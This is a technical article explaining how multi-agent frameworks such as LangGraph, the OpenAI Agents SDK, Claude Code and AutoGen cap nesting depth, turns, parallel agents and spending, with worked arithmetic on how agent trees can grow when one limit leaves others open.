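# Limits on nesting, steps and parallel agents in multi-agent frameworks

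## Agent trees and the quantities that can be limited

A multi-agent framework is software in which one AI agent can start other agents, give them parts of its task and collect their results. Those agents may be able to start more. Nothing in this process guarantees that it will end, so frameworks limit how many rounds an agent may run, how many layers of agents may form, how many agents may work at once, or how much they may spend. The limits differ between products, and limiting one quantity usually doesn't limit the others.

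### Agents, subagents and the spawn tool

An agent is a large language model (LLM) run by a program that gives it tools, such as functions for reading a file, searching the web or running a command. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model answers without requesting a tool or the program stops it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A turn is one call to the model and any tool calls that result from it.

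A spawn tool is listed with an agent's other tools and starts another agent. It is called `Agent` in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and `spawn_agent` in OpenAI's programming interface. When a model calls it, the framework opens a new context window (the text a model can take in at one time), adds instructions and a task description, and runs a new loop there. When that loop ends, its final report goes back to the agent that made the call. The new agent is a subagent, and the one at the top is the lead agent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation or the files the parent has read. It gets the parent's task description, its own instructions and, in most cases, standing material such as the project's written instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's state.

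A handoff is something else. There, one agent passes the conversation to another, which continues in its place, so no new layer forms underneath.

A subagent can start subagents of its own only if it has a working spawn tool. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which each subagent has the same tools and the same ability to spawn as its parent. A subagent that meets a complicated item can write a script that starts another generation. The agents form a tree, whose depth is the number of layers below the lead agent, which is at depth 0. OpenAI labels agents by their path, like files in folders, so an agent named `/root/reviewer/tester` is at depth 2.

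### Why developers split the work

The most common reason to use subagents is that an agent's context window is finite. Models also get worse at recalling what is in the window as it fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. This is partly because the architecture relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, and n tokens make n² pairs. A subagent explores in its own context window, where it may read tens of thousands of tokens, and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

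Splitting work among subagents can also save time. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, three subagents can make independent changes to three files in roughly the time one subagent takes to make one change. The gain depends on the tasks being independent, and tasks with different names can still depend on each other. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* recommend launching only tasks that are ready to run independently of the others.

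The remaining reason is specialisation. A developer can give each kind of subagent its own instructions, a shorter list of tools and a cheaper model. A code reviewer, for instance, can have tools for reading but none for editing. A reviewer with a fresh context is also better placed to give a second opinion, because it lacks the assumptions from the conversation where the code was written.

Subagents increase token use because each one makes its own model calls. According to the Texas slides, multi-agent work uses up to about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic's guide advises against subagents for small tasks, for chains in which each step needs the whole output of the previous one, and for parallel edits to the same file.

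### What a framework can count

Six quantities are open to limits, and products attach their own names to them.

- Steps or turns: how many times one agent's loop may go round. Claude Code has a field for this, `maxTurns`, in the definition of each subagent. LangGraph, a framework that represents a program as a graph of connected nodes, counts steps, and several nodes can run in one step.
- Depth: how many layers may form below the lead agent. OpenAI's *Subagents*, on the coding agent Codex, describes a setting called `agents.max_depth`, with the root session at 0.
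- Fan-out: how many agents one agent may start. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, on an open-source personal assistant, describes a near relative, a cap on the children that one agent has active at a time.
- Agents at once: how many may run at the same moment. A limit of this kind is a concurrency cap.
- Agents in total: how many may start over a whole run or session. OpenClaw has such a total cap for each group of workers in its Swarm feature.
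- Spending: how many tokens, how much money or how much time the work may use.

Each limit also needs a scope, which can matter more than the number itself. OpenAI's `max_concurrent_subagents` covers the entire tree below the root, while OpenClaw counts running children separately for each agent that spawns them. With five layers of subagents, a cap of three allows up to 363 subagents to run at once if it applies to each parent, but only three if it applies to the whole tree.

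### How large a tree can grow

That figure comes from a short sum. Suppose every agent starts b others, and spawning stops at depth D. The lead agent starts b agents at depth 1. Each of those starts b more, which makes b × b = b^2 agents at depth 2, and in general there are b^k agents at depth k. The number of subagents in the tree is therefore

S = b + b^2 + ... + b^D.

To get a closed form, multiply both sides by b and subtract the original sum. All the middle terms cancel, leaving (b − 1)S = b^(D+1) − b, so for any b above 1

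S = b(b^D − 1) / (b − 1).

When b is 1, the tree is a single chain and S equals D. The table gives the total number of subagents across all layers for a few values.

| Agents that each agent starts (b) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 39 | 120 | 363 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 155 | 780 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 | 111,110 |

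With b = 5, a tree has 5 subagents if it stops at depth 1, 30 at depth 2, 155 at depth 3 and 3,905 at depth 5. The bottom layer holds 3,125 of those 3,905, or about 80%. Adding a sixth layer increases the total about fivefold, to 19,530, while keeping five layers and raising b to 6 increases it only to 9,330.

These figures are maximums. Real trees are uneven and smaller, because most agents do their task themselves instead of starting subagents. But the configuration is realistic, since OpenClaw's defaults in October 2026 were five layers and five active children per agent. OpenClaw's cap applies to active children, so a parent can start another when one finishes. For OpenClaw, the formula therefore limits how many subagents can be active at once, and the total over a run can be higher.

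The lead agent has difficulty noticing how large the tree has grown. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from its direct children. This keeps the lead agent's context clean, but it also means that with b = 5 the lead agent gets five reports whether the tree below it holds 5 subagents or 3,905. If each subagent used 20,000 tokens, a modest figure by Anthropic's account, the larger tree would use about 78 million.

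### What each limit leaves open

A depth cap does not limit fan-out. Even with nesting switched off, a lead agent can start a thousand subagents, all at depth 1. If fan-out is capped at one but depth is not capped, each agent can still start another, and the chain can continue forever.

A concurrency cap limits the rate at which agents run, not the total number. If 20 agents may run at once and each takes five minutes, 240 can finish in an hour and 1,920 in an eight-hour night. The full tree of 3,905 would take a little over 16 hours, provided that parents gave up their places while waiting for their children. If each agent took only one minute, the same cap would allow 1,200 an hour.

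This gap exists in current products. Claude Code had a default limit of 20 agents at once in November 2026, but has no limit on the total over a session. OpenAI's interface caps the number of agents active at once across the whole tree, but has no fixed limit on depth or total. OpenAI's guide to Codex says the cap on open threads (running or waiting agents) "doesn't remove the cost and predictability risks of deeper recursion". It also warns that a higher depth limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out.

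A turn limit applies to one agent's loop. A call to a spawn tool uses part of one of the parent's turns, however much work the subagent does, and the subagent starts its own count. If every agent in the five-by-five tree may take ten turns, the 3,905 subagents and their lead can make 39,060 model calls without any agent exceeding its limit. Resuming an agent weakens the limit further. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents try to prove programs correct. Each subagent gets up to ten turns, but the parent can re-enter an old subagent's context with a fresh allowance. A separate budget of 50 model calls, shared by the parent and all its subagents, keeps the experiment finite. Five subagents that each used all ten turns would exhaust that budget.

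A cap on the total number of agents closes most of these gaps, but it doesn't limit how long each agent works. Ten agents can run up a large bill if one of them never stops. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) gives the example of a coding loop that retries an unreliable test until morning.

Spending caps are the broadest limit, because every agent and every turn draws on the same budget. They do not control how many agents run at once or how the money is divided among them, so one unproductive branch can use up the budget and halt the rest. Agents that share a cap can also overshoot it. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the company's hosted agent service checks the total before each model request and lets requests already under way finish. Each thread can go over by at most one request, so a session with 20 active threads can go over by up to 20 requests.

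A framework can bound total work in two ways. It can set one budget for the whole agent tree, or it can limit the number of agents, the turns each may take (including turns in resumed runs) and the tokens per turn. The second method needs all three limits, because the product of these quantities is unbounded if any one of them is.

### Enforced and advisory limits

The limits discussed so far are enforced, which means that the framework's code applies them whatever the model outputs, and agents cannot exceed them. Many of the numbers in multi-agent systems are advisory limits. These are numbers or rules in the text that the model reads, and the model may exceed them.

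Frameworks enforce these limits in several ways. At the depth limit, Claude Code normally withholds the spawn tool, so a subagent there does the work itself. At the concurrency cap, the tool is still present but the call fails with an error. In the pseudocode of *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, the program checks the parent's depth against the maximum before creating anything, and a parent at the maximum executes the task locally. Reaching Anthropic's session budget pauses the session and keeps its history, so work can resume if someone raises the cap.

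Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the clearest example of an advisory limit, although the feature's name misleadingly suggests a firm one. The model gets a token allowance for a whole agentic loop and tracks it through a running countdown in its context. The page calls the allowance "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more damage than finishing. A separate parameter, `max_tokens`, is enforced by cutting off the output, but it applies to each request, so it does not enforce the budget for the whole loop.

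Instructions about delegation are also advisory. OpenAI suggests that developers add a message such as "Do not spawn subagents unless the user explicitly asks", and a model will often comply, but the interface does not check that it has. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that, in its own product, the client program enforces settings regardless of what the model decides, while written project instructions shape behaviour but are not "a hard enforcement layer".

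Advice is still useful. A model told that its budget is running out can summarise what it has found, whereas an agent that hits a hard stop may lose track of its work halfway through an edit. It is often sensible to use both. In one of Anthropic's examples, a subagent for querying a database has a prompt instructing it to refuse requests to change data, and a script inspects each command before it runs and blocks those containing words such as `DELETE`. The equivalent for an agent tree is to suggest a number of workers in the prompt and set a somewhat higher cap in the code. Even then, the cap limits only the actions that the code checks. Claude Code, for example, checks its concurrency cap when the model starts a subagent but not when the model resumes one that had finished.

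Five parties can influence these numbers. The framework's maker decides which quantities the code can limit and chooses the defaults. A developer who builds on the framework sets parameters in a program or a request, and an administrator can impose settings on a whole organisation. The user may change a configuration file or ask for fewer agents. The model often chooses the actual fan-out within the limits the others set, but it doesn't always have that choice. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* distinguishes ordinary subagents, which Claude decides to start turn by turn, from workflows, which follow a plan written in a script.

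## LangGraph's recursion limit as a count of steps

LangGraph's main limit is called the recursion limit, but it counts the steps in a single run of a graph, not the layers of agents below the lead agent. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, defines it as a cap on how many "super-steps" one run may execute. The name causes confusion, and the entry for *recursion_limit* in the reference for the company's core library adds to it by describing the setting as the "Maximum number of times a call can recurse".

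### How a graph runs

A developer builds a graph out of nodes and edges. A node is an ordinary function, which might call a model, run a search or sort a list. An edge determines which node runs next. Some edges always lead to the same node, while a conditional edge uses a routing function to choose the next node based on the graph's state.

The state is a set of named values that all the nodes share. A node reads the state and returns updates to it. By default a new value replaces the old one, but a developer can attach a reducer, a function that combines the two. If two nodes each add a finding to the same list at the same time, a reducer that joins lists keeps both.

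LangGraph runs a graph in steps, a design it takes from Pregel, Google's system for processing large graphs. In each step, it runs every node that has received input, in parallel if there are several. When they have all finished, it merges their updates into the state and begins the next step. The run ends when no node has input waiting. A step has no standard size and may consist of one function that adds two numbers or a hundred agents that each work for an hour.

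### A cycle that exhausts the limit

LangChain's *How to create and control loops* has an example with two nodes, A and B, that each append their own letter to a shared list. After A runs, a routing function checks the list. If it has fewer than seven letters, B runs next and leads back to A. Otherwise the graph ends. The full run takes seven steps, four for A and three for B. With a recursion limit of four, the graph runs A, B, A and B, and then LangGraph raises an error, even though the loop has no bug and would have finished in three more steps.

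Other loops have no exit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows one in which an edge leads from `a` to `b` and another leads back to `a`. Raising the limit for such a graph only delays the failure and makes it more expensive. If `a` calls a model at two cents a call, a limit of 25 steps stops the loop after 13 calls, which cost 26 cents. LangGraph's current default for Python, 10,007 steps, stops it after 5,004 calls, which cost about $100.

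The standard agent in LangChain's library is also a two-node cycle, with one node for the model and one for its tools. In an April 2026 forum thread, *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50 without an error. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained from the source code that each model call takes one step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls the round contains. The run had about 16 rounds of tool calls, so it used 33 to 35 steps.

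A run with N model calls has N − 1 rounds of tools between them, and pawel-twardziak counts one more step for entering the graph, which makes 2N steps. A limit of 50 therefore allows 25 model calls. Developers can also add hooks, which are functions that run before or after each model call, for instance to shorten the conversation. The library turns each such hook into its own node, so a run with h hooks needs N(2 + h) steps. With one hook before the model and one after it, a limit of 50 allows only 12 model calls. Hooks that wrap around the call itself use no steps.

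Because the step count depends on such details, pawel-twardziak recommends limiting model calls and tool calls directly, with middleware (add-on code that runs around the agent's loop). In one suggested configuration, the middleware ends the run cleanly after 15 model calls or 60 tool calls, and the recursion limit is set to 200, high enough that only a runaway loop should reach it.

### A fan-out that uses one step

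Suppose a graph has to summarise 100 documents. A planning node writes the list of documents into the state. The conditional edge after it returns 100 `Send` objects, each naming the worker node and giving it one document. LangGraph runs the 100 workers in parallel in the next step, and a reducer collects their summaries. A last node then combines them. The graph has run its worker 100 times but used only three steps. If it handled one document per step instead, a limit of 25 would stop it about a quarter of the way through.

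`Send` is meant for lists whose length is known only at run time. If a model writes the list, it also determines the number of workers. A list of 10,000 documents would still use one step. If the graph loops back to the planning node for a new batch of 100 each round, a limit of 25 allows eight rounds of three steps, or 800 worker runs.

A separate setting in the run's configuration, `max_concurrency`, limits how many of these workers run at once. With a value of 10, a hundred workers that take one minute each need about ten minutes instead of one. The waiting workers belong to the same step, so the step count stays at three. This setting helps when a model provider limits request rates.

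### What happens at the limit

When a run exceeds its limit, LangGraph raises a `GraphRecursionError`, which the calling program receives instead of a result. LangGraph keeps the run's state only if the developer attached a checkpointer, a component that saves the state at the end of each step. The program can then read the state from the last completed step, or resume the same thread from there with no new input and a higher limit. The resumed run gets a full new allowance of steps, so a program that always resumes effectively has no limit.

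Without a checkpointer, an ordinary call loses the intermediate state. A program can avoid this by streaming the state after every step and keeping the latest copy, which contains the messages and tool results so far. But if the agent was supposed to return its answer in a fixed format, that answer will be missing because the final model call never took place.

A graph can also finish before it reaches the limit. In Python, a developer can add a field of the type described in LangChain's *RemainingSteps* to the state, and LangGraph updates it with the number of steps left. A routing function can then send the run to a closing node when, say, three steps remain, so that a research agent writes up what it has found instead of searching again. The developer has to reserve enough steps for the ending, which takes one step if it is a single node and more if it runs several checkers in parallel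 and then combines their verdicts.

The early finish is enforced if the routing function decides when to stop, but if the developer only puts the number of remaining steps in the model's prompt, the model may continue anyway.

### The default in each version

For years the default was 25 steps, and many guides still give that number. It is out of date for Python.

| Software | Default limit |
| :- | -: |
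| LangGraph for Python, before version 1.0.6 | 25 |
| LangGraph for Python, versions 1.0.6 to 1.1.3 | 10,000 |
| LangGraph for Python, version 1.1.4 and later | 10,007 |
| LangGraph for JavaScript, documentation as of December 2026 | 25 |

The newest Python release in late November 2026 was LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24*, so a current installation has a default limit of 10,007 steps. The JavaScript figure comes from LangChain's *Graph API overview*. Under these defaults, the same two-node agent with no hooks can make 12 model calls in JavaScript and about 5,000 in Python. A complex graph can reach the JavaScript limit without any bug, while the Python limit is so high that it stops little except endless loops, and only after thousands of steps.

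The core library's reference entry still gives 25 for Python too. That entry describes the general configuration object, and LangGraph applies its own default.

A developer can change the limit for one run by passing `recursion_limit` in its configuration, or `recursionLimit` in JavaScript. Python also has an environment variable, `LANGGRAPH_DEFAULT_RECURSION_LIMIT`, which LangChain introduced in March 2025, according to NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph 0.3.10*. These settings haven't always worked on hosted deployments. In October 2025, rkauf reported in *Increasing recursion limit on deployment* that a graph with a configured limit of 100 ran correctly on a local machine but stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service. Setting the environment variable there had no effect unless the program also passed a limit when it started the run.

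### Graphs inside graphs

Developers build agents with subagents in LangGraph by having a node call another graph, but they have been unsure how the recursion limit applies in that case. The question *How do subgraphs and recursion_limit interact?* describes a parent graph that runs nodes A, B and C in sequence, where B is itself a graph that runs D, E and F. The run uses six steps if one count covers both graphs, or three steps in each graph if they are counted separately.

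Published answers conflict on whether a nested graph's steps count toward its parent's limit. In *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, valtahomes asked how to stop runaway delegation, and the reply stated that the limit caps the total across the parent and its subgraphs. According to *langchain-langgraph-subgraphs*, a third-party guide, a nested graph's count starts again from zero.

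The source code supports the view that a nested graph counts its steps separately. The check that pawel-twardziak quotes compares two numbers, `step` and `stop`, which belong to the loop that runs a particular graph. Calling a nested graph creates a new loop with its own `step` and `stop`. LangGraph passes the parent's configuration down, so the nested graph normally inherits the value of the limit, but it doesn't inherit the steps already used. The parent graph counts the whole nested run as one step because it takes place inside one node.

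The limits of nested graphs therefore multiply. If every step of a parent graph calls one nested graph, and both have a limit of 25, the nested graph can run 625 steps in total. With the current Python default for both, the total is about 100 million. Parallel calls raise it further. Nesting depth doesn't count toward the limit. Thirty graphs nested inside one another, each with a single node, use one step each, so none of them comes near a limit of 25.

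When a nested graph exceeds its limit, the error appears in the parent node that called it. If the node's code doesn't catch it, the parent's run fails too. The October 2025 thread *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry* asks for the parent to be able to retry with other parameters, fall back to a safer path, or record the failure and continue. Code inside the calling node can do any of these, since a node is an ordinary function.

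A developer who wants a limit on the whole tree has to build one. The example code in the reply to valtahomes lowers the nested graph's limit to six steps and counts subagent calls in the parent's state, allowing at most two. This counter works when subagents run one at a time, but nodes in the same step all read the state as it was when the step began. If ten of them check the counter when it is at zero, all ten go ahead. To cap a parallel fan-out, the graph has to limit the number of workers before starting them, for instance by cutting the list to the permitted length.

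### Deep Agents

Users of LangGraph's subagents can use Deep Agents, LangChain's library of ready-made agents that plan, work with files and delegate. Most don't wire graphs together by hand. A deep agent spawns a subagent by calling the `task` tool with a description of the work and the subagent's name. Every deep agent has a general-purpose subagent unless the developer replaces it or turns it off.

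A deep agent is a LangGraph graph, so the recursion limit applies to it, and the caller can set the limit for each run. The reply to valtahomes uses 12 as an example. By the formula above, 12 steps allow at most six model calls with five rounds of tools between them, and fewer if the agent has hooks. But the lead agent can issue several `task` calls in one turn, and they run in parallel as one round, so calling ten subagents uses one of its steps, the same as calling one.

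Two further ways of delegating make the number of steps a weaker measure of the work done. *Introducing Dynamic Subagents in Deep Agents* (Runkle, Francis and Lovell, 2026) describes agents that write a short script to start subagents, instead of requesting them one call at a time. LangChain's *Use interpreters to dispatch and orchestrate Deep Agents subagents from code* gives an example in which the script finds every file in a directory and starts one reviewer per file, all in parallel. A directory of 400 files would produce 400 reviewers from a single tool call, which is one step for the lead agent. The feature is on by default for any deep agent that has subagents and a code interpreter, but a developer can disable it.

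The other way is to run subagents asynchronously. An ordinary subagent runs inside the lead agent's run, and the lead agent waits for it to finish. LangChain also offers subagents that run on a server in their own threads. The lead agent gets a task number at once and carries on working. The subagent's steps count towards a separate run with its own step limit.

Whether a subagent can start more subagents depends on how the developer defined it. Most definitions have a few fields, such as a name, instructions, tools and a model. According to Context7, a service that publishes summaries of code libraries, a subagent defined this way gets components for planning, using files and summarising its history. That list doesn't include the component that supplies `task`, the tool for starting subagents, so an ordinary subagent appears unable to start others, and the tree stops at depth 1.

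A developer can get around this by supplying a finished LangGraph graph as the subagent. LangChain requires only that the graph's state has a list of messages. The graph could be another deep agent, whose own subagents could also be deep agents. The developer sets the possible depth by choosing how to nest the agents, and the recursion limit doesn't check it. LangChain's guide mentions a `researcher:max_depth` key, but only as an example of a value that a developer might pass to one subagent. The key has an effect only if the developer's own code reads it.

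Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding agent for the terminal, also has a minimum recursion limit of 25, because lower values would break valid runs. If a user configures 10, the program ignores it and uses the next setting that applies, or the default. A user who lowers the limit to save money may therefore end up with a much higher one.

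## Turn limits and handoffs in the OpenAI Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK is an open-source Python and JavaScript library for building agents into an application. Its main limit, `max_turns`, counts the model calls in a single run, which makes it easier to predict than LangGraph's count of steps. Agents connected by a handoff share one run and one count, while an agent used as a tool gets its own run and a new count.

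### The run loop

A program starts an agent by passing it to the SDK's `Runner` along with some input, such as a user's message. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the loop that follows. The runner calls the current agent's model, and the model's output determines what happens next:

- If the output has the type that the developer asked for and contains no tool calls, the run ends and returns it.
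- If the output contains tool calls, the runner executes them, adds the results to the input and calls the model again.
- If the output is a handoff, the runner makes the other agent the current one and calls that agent's model.

OpenAI's *Runner* counts each model call, together with any tool calls it leads to, as one turn. For example, a support agent listing a customer's open orders might look up the customer's profile in its first turn, request the orders in its second, and write the answer in its third. The standard LangChain agent would need about six of LangGraph's steps for the same work. A limit of ten turns allows nine rounds of tool calls and an answer.

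According to OpenAI's *Agents*, developers can use the `tool_use_behavior` setting to make the first tool's output the final result, which ends the run after one turn. Another setting prevents a common endless loop, which happens when a developer requires the model to use a tool and it can never give a plain answer. By default, the SDK removes that requirement after the agent has used a tool.

OpenAI also uses "turn" for a whole run, which it calls "one application-level turn" in a conversation. When the user replies, the program starts another run with a new `max_turns` allowance. The setting therefore limits the work done for one message but not the length of the conversation.

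### Reaching the limit

Version 0.16.0 of the Python library, which OpenAI released on 7 May 2026, let developers switch off the turn limit by passing `max_turns=None`. If they leave the argument out, the limit is ten turns. The JavaScript library has the same default, and OpenAI added the equivalent option, `maxTurns=null`, in version 0.10.0. The developer sets the limit in code, and neither the model nor the person using the application can raise it unless the developer builds a way to do so.

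Passing the turn limit explicitly is safer than relying on the default, which a new version could change. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* says the version numbers begin with zero because the SDK "is still evolving rapidly", and that minor versions may break existing code. OpenAI published ten further minor versions between 7 May and 24 November 2026.

If the model doesn't produce a final output within the turn limit, the SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception instead of returning a result. In the forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the agent's answer or the last tool result, even though the agent seemed to have done part of the work. The developer caught the exception and tried one more round, but got the same exception.

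Since version 0.8.0, from February 2026, developers have been able to supply a function as the error handler for `max_turns`. If an agent uses up its turns, the SDK returns the function's output as the final result. In OpenAI's example, an agent has three turns to analyse a long transcript. If it runs out, the user sees a message asking for a narrower request. The handler can also keep this message out of the conversation history, so the model doesn't read it as its own answer in the next run. The agent doesn't get an extra turn to summarise its findings.

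A run can reach the turn limit even when its task is short. Before version 0.15.0, from May 2026, this could happen when the developer had asked for structured output and the model refused the request. The refusal didn't fit the required format, so the loop tried again until it reached the limit. The SDK now raises a separate exception for refusals.

### Handoffs share one count

A handoff appears to the model as a tool. If an agent can hand the conversation to a refund agent, its list of tools includes one named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls it, the refund agent takes over and normally receives the whole conversation so far. Handoffs don't add a level of nesting, however many take place.

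All agents in a chain of handoffs share one turn count. OpenAI's *Handoffs* states that "Handoffs stay within a single run", and `max_turns` is set per run. The model call that requests a handoff uses one turn.

Suppose a customer disputes a charge and wants a refund. The billing agent has instructions to pass on all refunds, and the refund agent has instructions to pass on all disputed charges. The billing agent hands over in turn 1, the refund agent hands back in turn 2, and so on. After ten turns, each agent has made five model calls, and the SDK raises `MaxTurnsExceeded`, which stops the loop without an answer for the customer. If each agent had its own limit of ten turns, the exchange would last 20 calls.

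With `max_turns=None`, no turn limit would stop these two agents. Each call would also tend to cost more than the last, because the conversation grows with every transfer.

The simplest remedy is to remove one of the two routes. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent can hand over to a billing agent or a refund agent, and neither can hand back, so a run can include at most one transfer. If the agents need to pass work in both directions, the developer can attach an `on_handoff` function that counts transfers and an `is_enabled` function that disables the handoff once the count reaches, say, three. The agent that has the conversation at that point must handle the request itself.

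The "nested handoffs" option packs the earlier conversation into a single message for the next agent. Despite its name, it doesn't create layers of agents. OpenAI has left it off by default since version 0.7.0, from January 2026.

### Agents used as tools start a new count

A developer can also turn an agent into a tool with the `as_tool` method. In an example from OpenAI's *Tools*, a lead agent has two such tools, one agent that translates into Spanish and one that translates into French. When the lead agent calls the Spanish one, the SDK starts an inner run, waits for the translation and returns it as a tool result. The translator receives only the input the lead agent wrote for it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this arrangement when a manager should stay in control of the reply, and a handoff when a specialist should take it over.

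The inner run has its own turn limit. In the SDK's source code as of April 2026, `as_tool` accepts a `max_turns` value, which defaults to ten regardless of the caller's limit. A developer who cuts the caller to three turns to save money may therefore save less than expected. If the caller uses one tool-agent in each turn, the run can still make 33 model calls, three by the caller and 30 by the tool-agents.

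Suppose a research manager has a limit of ten turns, and its search agent has a limit of ten turns per call. The manager calls the search agent once in each of its first nine turns and writes its answer in the tenth. If every search uses all ten turns, the run succeeds after 100 model calls, 90 by the search agent and ten by the manager.

If the manager also calls the search agent in its tenth turn, the total rises to 110 and the manager's run fails. The SDK still carries out the last search, because it executes tool calls as part of the turn that requested them, but the manager has no turn left to read the result.

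The search agent can also hand off to another agent during its own run. Both then share the search run's ten turns, and the manager's turn count doesn't change.

When an inner run reaches its turn limit, the manager's run usually continues, because by default the SDK converts the exception into an error message for the manager's model. The model may then call the same agent again, which gets another ten turns. If the developer sets `failure_error_function=None`, the SDK raises the exception instead.

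In the April 2026 code, an inner run inherits the caller's general configuration unless the developer gives it another. It doesn't inherit the caller's `max_turns` handler, so a handler that ends the manager's run cleanly won't do the same for the search agent's. To end the search agent's run cleanly too, the developer can start it from an ordinary function tool. OpenAI's example of such a function allows five turns. If the function is asynchronous, it can also have a timeout, which `as_tool` doesn't offer.

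The inner run adds its token use to the same record as the caller's. Developers can read the combined total in their code, but in April 2026 the SDK's run settings had no token budget.

### Parallel tool calls

A model can request several tools in one response, and those tool calls all count as one turn. If the manager calls five search agents in every turn instead of one, and each agent can take ten turns, the maximum rises from 110 model calls to 510. The manager makes ten of these calls, and the 50 search runs make the other 500.

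The growth is faster if the search agents have tool-agents of their own. Let m be the number of turns in each run, k the number of tool-agents that an agent calls per turn, and M(D) the largest possible number of model calls with D layers below the lead agent. An agent without tool-agents makes at most m calls, so M(0) = m. An agent with tool-agents makes m calls itself, and in each of its m turns it starts k runs with one layer fewer. This gives

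M(D) = m(1 + k × M(D − 1)).

The table shows the result for ten turns per run.

| Tool-agents called per turn (k) | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 110 | 1,110 | 11,110 |
| 2 | 210 | 4,210 | 84,210 |
| 5 | 510 | 25,510 | 1,275,510 |

These figures are maximums, but every run behind the figure of 1,275,510 keeps to a limit of ten turns.

Two settings restrict parallel calls, with quite different effects. The SDK sends the first, `parallel_tool_calls`, to the model's provider. Setting it to `False` requests at most one tool call per response, which corresponds to the first row of the table. The manager's turn limit then also limits how many search agents it can call, since ten turns allow at most ten calls. The searches take longer because they run one after another.

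The other setting, `max_function_tool_concurrency`, added in version 0.16.0, limits how many function tools the SDK runs at once on the developer's side. It is unset by default. Like any concurrency cap, it slows the work down without reducing the number of model calls.

A developer can set `parallel_tool_calls` in the outermost run's configuration, where it overrides the settings of individual agents. Inner runs inherit that configuration by default, so setting it once can apply to the whole tree of runs. The concurrency setting is in the same configuration, but each nested run appears to apply it separately. If it is set to 2, a manager could run two search agents at once, and each of those could run two tool-agents, for a total of four at the bottom layer.

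Neither setting controls what happens inside a tool. If a function tool's code starts 100 agents in a loop, the SDK counts this as one tool call in one turn.

A developer can use `needs_approval` to require approval for sensitive or expensive agents used as tools. The SDK then pauses the run before the agent starts and resumes it after the application records a decision.

### Depth without a limit

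The SDK had no limit on nesting depth in April 2026. The `as_tool` code didn't check how many runs were already waiting above the new one, and the run configuration had no field to limit depth or the total number of agents.

In most programs, the developer's design keeps the tree of agents finite. If a manager has search agents as tools, and the search agents have only a web search tool, the tree can't go beyond depth 1. A developer can build three layers the same way, by giving each layer only the agents in the next layer.

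This protection disappears if an agent can call itself. A developer can make this possible by converting an agent with `as_tool` and adding the result to the agent's own list of tools. If the model calls that tool in its first turn, the SDK starts an inner run of the same agent, whose model can do the same. The chain may be 50 layers deep while every agent in it is still on turn 1 of 10, so the turn limit never takes effect. The chain continues until a model stops delegating or something else goes wrong, for example if the computer runs out of memory or the account runs out of credit.

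A developer can prevent this by adding a total cap. Inner runs started with `as_tool` normally receive their caller's context object, which holds data that the developer's code shares across a run. A counter in that object can therefore cover the whole tree of runs.

A counter check in `is_enabled` can let too many agents start, because the SDK evaluates `is_enabled` while it prepares the list of tools for a model call. If there is room for one more agent, the tool is listed, and the model may then call it five times in one response. A function tool that checks and increases the counter immediately before it starts each agent avoids this problem. The function must pass the shared context to the inner run, or the next layer will begin with a different counter.

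### Subagent features added in 2026

OpenAI extended the SDK considerably in April 2026 with version 0.14.0. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* introduced sandbox agents, which work with files and commands in a controlled workspace. Subagents were planned separately, and OpenLink Software's *The Next Evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) marked them "Coming Soon".

OpenAI's (2026) description of version 0.26.0, from 24 November, still lists two ways to delegate, handoffs and agents used as tools, and its core concepts include no separate subagent feature. A developer who wants the model to start agents freely has to write a tool for that.

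An experimental tool lets an SDK agent delegate work to Codex. A Codex task may involve many commands and file edits, but the SDK counts it as one tool call within one turn. Codex's own settings govern any subagents it starts. OpenAI also offers an Agents API for long-running tasks. With that API, OpenAI runs a managed version of Codex's software for the developer, whereas the Agents SDK runs inside the developer's application.

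## Stopping rules and delegation in AutoGen and CrewAI

AutoGen and CrewAI are open-source frameworks for groups of agents with different jobs, such as a writer and a critic. In AutoGen, which Microsoft developed, the agents take turns in a shared conversation, and the developer sets the rules that end it. Most AutoGen teams have no limit unless the developer adds one. In CrewAI, agents work through a list of tasks and can pass work to one another. CrewAI limits each agent's work on a task by default, but it doesn't limit how often agents delegate.

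### A shared conversation

AutoGen calls a group of agents a team. After each agent replies, the others receive its message and the team selects the next speaker. In a round-robin team, the agents speak in a fixed order. In a selector team, a model picks the next speaker. In a swarm, the current speaker hands over to another agent, similar to a handoff in the OpenAI Agents SDK. The agents take turns at the same level, so adding more of them to a team does not add nesting.

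A turn in AutoGen is one agent's whole reply, which may contain several model calls. By default, an assistant agent in version 0.7.5 calls the model once per reply and runs any tools the model requests, but doesn't call the model again to interpret the results. A developer can allow more rounds with `max_tool_iterations`.

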